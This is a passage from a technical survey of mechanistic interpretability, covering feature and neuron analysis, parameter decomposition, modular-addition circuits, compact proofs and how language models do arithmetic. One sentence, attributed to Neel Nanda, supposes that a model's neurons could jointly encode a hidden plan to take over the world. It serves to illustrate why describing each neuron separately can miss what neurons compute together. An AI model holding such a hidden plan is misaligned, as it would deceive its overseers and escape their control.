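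Lindsey and colleagues used the graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they believed they had captured only a small part of the mechanism. They checked the graphs by suppressing or adding features in the original model and observing whether later features and the output changed as expected. These checks are necessary because a graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original.

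### What interpretability scores measure

Much of the evidence for learned features comes from automated scores. Typically, a language model describes a feature from the passages that activate it most, and then that model or another uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. SAE and transcoder features tend to score better than neurons on these tests.

Researchers tested these scores by training SAEs on transformers with random parameters. The usual aggregate scores were often about as good as for trained models. One possible reason is that the structure is already in the data. A random network still turns every occurrence of the word "Paris" into similar vectors, so an SAE can find a direction for it, and "the word Paris" is an easy label to verify. Random networks may also create some of the structure themselves. Some features in trained models clearly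 come from learned computation, but a high average score does not show that a model computes with the features, so studies need a random network as a baseline.

*DUNE* (2026), which splits single neurons into more specific subunits, gives an example of the same problem in neurons. One neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, has an interpretability score of 0.93 even though it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another, with a score of 0.79, responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software.

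Transcoders may also add less than their scores suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning that their input and output directions line up with those of a single MLP neuron and they are active when it is. The remaining features vary with the random seed used in training and do not match the MLP's response to small changes in its input. But they represent many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents.

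If two training runs on the same model produce different features, at most one set can be the model's own units, and possibly neither is. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer the model's algorithm from the features, but it matters less to someone who only wants to detect a topic.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. The aim is to split the model's parameters into pieces such that only a few are needed on any one input. In the version that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published in 2025 as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple matrices:

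W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece measures how much of the direction v_c is in its input and writes that amount along u_c. Many such sums give the same W, so the method needs a way to choose between them. A small extra network estimates an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. The method then runs the model with

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

and r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 can take any strength, and the output should not change. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights, the randomly weakened model gives the same output, and as few pieces as possible are important on each input.

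The random strengths guard against a false explanation. Two pieces might cancel each other, so that removing both doesn't change the output. If their strengths vary independently, they no longer cancel, and the output changes.

This approach is attractive for studying algorithms because the pieces are parts of the model itself and add up to the whole. It also applies to attention matrices, which transcoders do not. In the 2025 work, the method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire then turned to language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026.

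A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. Splitting it generally takes at least 1,000 pieces with 2,000 numbers each, or two million numbers, plus the network that estimates each piece's importance. Someone still has to work out what each piece does and how the active pieces combine.

### Training a model to be readable

All these methods are attempts to find a better way to divide a finished model. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. Each neuron can then connect to only a few others, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

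They trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still performed well. On average, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models with a similar loss (the error in predicting the next token).

The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe as an algorithm. One neuron in the first layer detects that a quotation mark is present, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. This explanation includes attention, so the analysis doesn't need to freeze it.

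Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models with the same capability. The finding also comes from a model they built to be readable. An ordinary language model might close strings in the same way, but showing this would take separate evidence, and their attempts to link sparse models to existing dense ones were preliminary.

Another option is to make the activations sparse rather than the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which only the most active neurons pass on a signal. One neuron responds to the moral at the end of a story, another to loud noises. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate each one. Its average accuracy was 0.866, 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss. That implies about 0.61 for the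 ordinary model, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. These scores need the same caution as those for SAEs.

### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He had helped to create the view he now rejects by co-writing the 2020 paper that introduced superposition with the example of a car feature spread over dog neurons in InceptionV1. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so it was not a hidden car feature.

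His essay reports a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and auditors do not yet understand 2% to 4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many recent models multiply two numbers,

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h),

where h is the vector entering the MLP, g and u are learned directions, and SiLU is a smoother relative of ReLU. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign may have its own meaning. Counting poles separately makes the figures look better than counting whole neurons would, though the model does use the two signs differently.

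Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 his team at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of them, even by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so the bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, rightly warns against reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement, since the models, tools and criteria all differ.

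He attributes apparently mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Under superposition, by contrast, the grouping would be arbitrary.

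The best-known mixed neuron, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shapes. Almost any two things have something in common, so this description is more convincing if it also predicts new cases. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

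He blames the disorder in InceptionV1's late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. When he added later improvements to the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than arbitrary mixtures of concepts. This is evidence against the idea that networks necessarily mix unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons, but it comes from image models, and language models may have far more concepts to store.

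Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it counts as having a single function depends on how weak an activation the auditor includes.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to this point. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its example neurons still looked polysemantic, which means that each seemed to have several unrelated meanings. Hindustan Times reports that he was also concerned that understanding some of what a neuron does does not guarantee that nothing important is missing.

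The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts on each forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

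Tigges and colleagues then tested descriptions of neurons written by AI agents. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since a rough idea of the topic may be enough. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a replacement could reverse. The descriptions are useful but leave part of the neuron's effect unexplained, and they work best when it fires strongly.

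Cammarata is a co-author of that paper, so independent evidence is especially useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it seem to have two unrelated functions, but its contribution is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports the practical part of Cammarata's case, but is weaker evidence for his explanation of how neurons come to group their inputs.

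### From readable neurons to an algorithm

Correct one-line descriptions of every neuron in a model would not be enough to explain how it computes an answer. For 36 + 59, an analyst might find active neurons for "one number is in the thirties", "the answer ends in 5" and "the answer is between 80 and 100". This list would not show whether the model had carried a one, combined a rough estimate with a last digit, or looked up part of the answer. To find out, the analyst would need to know which neurons influence which others and what changing one of them does. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues, who took a step in this direction by building circuits for subject–verb agreement from MLP neurons. These circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits built from SAE features.

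A description of what makes a neuron fire can also miss what the neuron does. Cammarata himself now thinks of neurons less as nouns than as control flow, with a neuron often letting signals through one region of the network or keeping them out (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*). Explaining how a model copies a name or compares two numbers also requires describing the attention heads that bring the information together.

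Removing 92.2% of the activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still leaves 320 neurons per layer for every token, so a model with 40 such layers would use 12,800 neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore require longer explanations even if their neurons are more specific.

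Nanda's concern about combinations applies here too. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Someone who read a description of each neuron separately would not discover the plan. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

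Cammarata expects neurons to become easier to explain as the work progresses, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he suggests that explaining neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls this idea highly speculative. Readable neurons would make it much easier to propose an algorithm and choose where to intervene. Researchers would still have to find the steps that connect the neurons and show that those steps predict what the model does when they change an intermediate result.

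## What does a fully worked-out algorithm look like in a small model?

Researchers have come closest to explaining an algorithm completely in small networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by p, so for p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to do this for p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest.

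The network soon got all the training pairs right but did poorly on unseen pairs, so it had memorised answers without learning to add. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

### Adding on a circle

The trained network represents each number by its position on several circles. Each circle has a frequency k, and the number a sits at the point

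(cos w_k a, sin w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/p.

Adding angles wraps around in the same way as modular addition. For p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced 51.4 degrees apart around a circle, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees. That is the position of 2, which equals 5 + 4 mod 7.

The network has the coordinates of the two points but not their angles. It gets the coordinates of the sum from two trigonometric identities:

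cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

To score a candidate answer c, it rotates the result back by the angle of c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc.

This step is easy for a network because cos wc and sin wc are constants that the output weights can store. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The logit for c adds up these values over a few frequencies, each with a positive weight α_k:

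logit(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4 again, with all weights equal to 1:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency would rank 2 first, but only with a score of 1 against 0.62 for the runner-up. The lead is much smaller for larger primes. With p = 113, frequency 14 alone gives a score of 0.998 to a number 8 away from the right answer. Frequency 35 gives the same number −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

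### How well the formula fits

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has a norm less than 0.55% of the full matrix's. Along the ten matching directions, the neurons' activity followed the predicted cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), which explained over 90% of the variance.

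The identities require products, which two of the attention heads help compute. In these heads, the attention weights and the values they multiply vary at the same frequency, so the output contains terms such as cos wa · cos wb. The other two heads mainly amplify the inputs.

With only five coefficients, the formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each candidate answer to each pair of inputs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss, but removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The network's performance therefore depends on the five frequencies, and most of the rest of the logits seems to be noise.

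The analysis has some gaps. Simple functions of a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well, but they described the other 79 less well. The analysis also showed which products the MLP outputs, but not how its neurons can compute them when all they do is cut off negative values. It also doesn't explain why the network uses those particular frequencies. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

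### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss with only these five frequencies kept, and again with only these five removed.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built the circular mechanism, but its test loss stayed high. Deleting all the other frequencies then would already have improved its answers to unseen pairs. The test loss dropped only in the last phase, up to about 14,000 passes, when the network lost what it had memorised.

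Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights. The circular mechanism needs smaller weights than the memorised answers, so it eventually replaces them. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. Barez and colleagues cite later work by Varma and others that treats grokking as a competition between the two mechanisms. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise loses the ability again. But the original measures can be computed only after training, because they require the frequencies of the finished network.

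### The clock and the pizza

Other networks solve the same task differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the Clock and compared it with what a network learns when its attention is constant. Such a network gives both inputs equal weight, so its attention heads can't multiply anything. They can only add the two points on the circle, which gives the midpoint between them (up to a constant factor):

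½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

where E_a and E_b are the positions of a and b. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains, this step is linear in the two positions, while the Clock needs products of them.

The midpoint lies on a line whose angle is half that of a + b. The MLP therefore has to double the angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza, because the midpoints for each answer fall into a pair of opposite slices. Its logits are

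logit(c) = Σ_k |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart the inputs are. For p = 7, 1 + 1 and 5 + 4 both equal 2 modulo 7. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 3 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 3 for 1 + 1, but only 0.90 + 0.62 + 0.22 ≈ 1.75 for 5 + 4. Both methods still choose 2, so the difference shows up only in the logits.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on networks trained with p = 59. When they reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The reduced network answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly. It failed on pairs at nearly opposite points of the circle, as the Pizza algorithm should, because the midpoint of such a pair is close to the centre and its direction gives little information about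 the sum.

The 75% for the wrong formula shows that a wrong formula can still fit well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the other formula still explained 81% of the variance. A more informative test is whether adding the Pizza's terms to the Clock's improves the fit. This improved the fit by 19 percentage points on artificial Pizza data, but by at most 0.12 points in the networks the study trained.

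Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to fully learned. The networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to use both methods, on different circles. But these two well-understood algorithms cover only a minority of the networks in the experiments. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had embeddings that passed the test for circles, and the share was 6% to 12% among networks with two to four layers. The threshold was strict, but in other networks the embeddings of the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the study did not work out how those networks add.

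### Inside the MLP

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does this. In a Pizza network, each neuron shifts the half-angle by its own amount φ, and its output weights contain a shift of 2φ. If the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

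∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that people use to estimate the area under a curve. In the network they studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%.

They also found that this network's logits fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with 98% of the variance explained against 86%, even though its attention was constant. This is because each neuron also carries a weaker signal at twice its main frequency, which adds support for the right answer when the inputs are nearly opposite, where the Pizza algorithm is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought they mattered little for the final predictions.

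Yip and colleagues trained 151 such networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, as their explanation requires. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions.

### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, since one shuffle followed by another is another shuffle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a method that works for every finite group. In this method, the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices of the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to the Clock.

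They reported that networks consistently learn this method, but that the matrices a network uses and the order in which it learns them are arbitrary. They called this mixed evidence for the universality that Olah and colleagues had proposed.

Stander and colleagues repeated the experiments on shuffles in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded instead that the networks rely on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the full one. For example, 24 of the 120 shuffles move the top card to second place, and these 24 form a coset. If the first shuffle moves the top card to fourth place and the second moves the fourth card to second place, the combined shuffle must be one of these 24. A few facts of this kind identify the exact shuffle.

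Both groups had trained similar networks on the same task and supported their explanations with evidence from inside the networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both explanations left out much of the networks' internal structure, and proposed a third that combines the two and accounts for the missing structure. So an explanation can pass the usual tests and still be incomplete, even for a network this small.

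### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of a single algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows down the candidates, and because 7 and 13 have no common factor and 7 × 13 = 91, the two together leave only 10.

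A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a wave can still group numbers approximately as a factor would. With modulus 66, a neuron that follows cos(2π · 11a/66) has the same value at 0, 6, 12, 18 and all other multiples of 6, so its output depends only on the remainder after division by 6. With modulus 67, the same frequency gives 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.982 at 12 and 0.961 at 18. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers with such similar values an approximate coset. In their account, the neurons at each frequency give more weight to an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and the logits sum these contributions across all frequencies.

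They also calculate how many frequencies this takes. For modulus n, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if the number m of randomly chosen frequencies satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = ½ and δ = 0.1, this gives m > 3.9, so four frequencies are enough, which is consistent with the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. Squaring the modulus only doubles the number needed in this example. In networks trained on many prime and composite moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

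McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers. In many of these networks, replacing the neurons with fitted waves kept accuracy at 100%, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first. For modulus 66, the networks used frequencies that produce exact cosets more often than others, which also supports the theory.

The proposal identifies something these networks share by leaving out how each one combines its two inputs. The Clock and the Pizza still predict different logits for 5 + 4, so whether they count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description should be. The extension to shuffles is less well supported, because it relies on the coset account of Stander and colleagues rather than new experiments. McCracken and colleagues did not test any groups between the extremes of modular addition and shuffles. They also could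 not explain why a simple network without learned embeddings uses every available frequency, while adding embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) credits this framework with unifying the known addition algorithms and extends the circle method to multiplication. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7, so 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 5 by 4, a network can add the exponents, which gives 9, or 3 after wrapping around at 6. The answer is 3³ = 27, which equals 6 modulo 7, as does 5 × 4 = 20. Earlier work had found no small set of frequencies in networks that multiply, but Nguyen shows that a simple pattern appears when the numbers are arranged by exponent.

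A pretrained language model may use yet another method. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months or hours by computing an ordinary sum and then converting it to a position in the cycle, rather than adding on the cycle directly.

### Scoring an explanation with a proof

Most of these studies tested an explanation by how well it fits the network or by what happens after an ablation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used the explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right.

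"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The single attention head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy. A compact proof instead uses this explanation of the network to cover many inputs at once, and allows for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation misses something important, the guaranteed accuracy is low. An explanation therefore scores well if it gives a short proof that accuracy is high.

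| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because the explanation is only approximately true. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number. They gave better guarantees for networks where this assumption was closer to true, even when the proofs were equally long. The relationship was loose, accounting for about 41% of the variation where it was clearest.

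Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to proving a useful guarantee. Suppose that ten parts of a network each add an error of at most 0.1. The errors may largely cancel, but unless we can prove that they do, we have to allow for a total error of 1. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

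Yip and colleagues found the same gap when they applied the method to modular addition. Using their explanation of the MLP, they could prove only that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. This is still evidence for the explanation, because a useless one would not have let them prove any bound below 100%. But the proof leaves much of the network's accuracy unexplained.

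*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can score any causal explanation for accuracy and simplicity together, however researchers arrived at it. The method can also show where an explanation stops applying. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, for example, obtained guarantees for a large fraction of its networks, and many of the networks where the proofs failed turned out not to fit the proposed explanation.

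## How do pretrained language models add numbers?

Ordinary sums do not wrap around at a fixed number as modular sums do, so it isn't obvious that a circular method would help a pretrained language model add. Most models that researchers have studied read and write each number as a single token. Llama 3, for example, has a token for every number from 0 to 999. The prompt therefore contains no separate digits to add column by column, and the model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

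### Rough size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, worded in five ways (such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:"), after which it got 99.7% of new sums right. They used the logit lens to read off a provisional answer at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, these answers were usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one.

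They also converted the output of each attention block and MLP into logits for all the possible answers. Some blocks raised the logits of all numbers close to the right answer, while others raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers. A Fourier transform splits such patterns into waves, and the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In this example, the five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to identify 108 as the answer.

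Long and short waves complement each other. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 can rule out 300, but it barely separates 108 from its neighbours, because its height at 107 and 109 is still more than 99.99% of the maximum. A wave of period 2 that peaks at 108 is at its lowest at 107 and 109, but it has the same value at 300 as at 108.

Zhou and colleagues filtered these waves out of the blocks' outputs to test whether the model relies on them. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards. Short waves are those with periods of up to about 10.

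| Waves removed | From the MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Without long waves from the MLPs, the model often missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. It missed by less than 6 when the short waves from attention were removed instead. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly computes the remainder. These roles may overlap more than the results suggest, because the filter removes only what the model's final matrix could use directly. An MLP could still compute a remainder and pass it to later attention heads in another form.

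The short waves come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random parameters, it reached 94.4% accuracy, showed no short waves, and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small, also trained from random parameters, reached 54%. When they gave it the pretrained model's starting vectors for numbers, which already contain the waves, it reached 100% in all five runs.

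There is less evidence for models without extra training on addition. Two open models, GPT-J and Phi-2, showed similar waves when Zhou and colleagues prompted them with four worked examples. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they could examine only the wrong answers, which were all off by multiples of 10. A model that got the remainder after division by 10 right but the size wrong would produce such answers, but so would a model that added digit by digit and made an error in the tens column.

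Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a similar split. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another determines its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, describe these as a coarse and a fine-grained pathway. Like every attribution graph, this one covers a single prompt.

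### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made a more specific claim about how models store numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without further training. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In this account, the residual stream at a number a is approximately

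h(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ, where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

and C is a matrix that they fitted to the model's activations. B(a) has nine entries. The first grows steadily with the number, and each cosine and sine pair moves around a circle. A point that circles while it also moves forward traces a helix, like the thread of a screw, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalized helix.

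To test the formula, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced the vector at the first number with the formula's vector for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own vector for that number, so the formula reproduced about 86% of the effect. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the same numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula doesn't work merely because it is flexible enough to fit any data.

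The helix also works well for subtracting 23, but less well for multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5. On those two tasks, the nine main directions of variation in GPT-J's number vectors, which were found without assuming circles, preserved more of the effect than the helix did, so the vectors evidently contain something that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest that a model would use circles, even for sums that don't wrap around, because circles with short periods can correct small errors. A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors very closely (R² = 0.997), so in principle the model could add by moving along it. When they added this way, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 were correct, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. A small error in position along the line is enough to turn 95 into 94.

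They then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits, with help from a few heads. Twenty of the model's 448 heads accounted for about 84% of the heads' total contribution. With all but 1% of the neurons fixed at their average values, the model still got 80% of the prompts right. Replacing the inputs to the remaining 1% with fitted waves in a, b and a + b preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

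Kantamneni and Tegmark say this procedure is the Clock from the small modular-addition networks. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the helix, because they could not find the step where the MLPs multiply sines and cosines. A different calculation might produce the same output from the same inputs, as the Pizza does in modular addition. The helix of the sum also reproduced less of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think this model likely uses modified algorithms.

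GPT-J's mistakes are evidence against the idea that it adds by carrying digits. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. If the model sometimes dropped a carry, answers that were 10 too low should be more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this. Instead, the logits peak every 10 numbers, so when the correct answer is 95, 85 and 105 also get high logits.

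### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and concluded that models do not use one coherent procedure for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. For each operation, they used 100 prompts that the model answered correctly to search for a circuit, then tested the circuit on 100 more.

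In Llama3-8B, the arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues studied had an average faithfulness of 0.96. This score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so it can be high even when the right answer doesn't come first. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. A probe could read the answer at that position from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers looked for the calculation in the later MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

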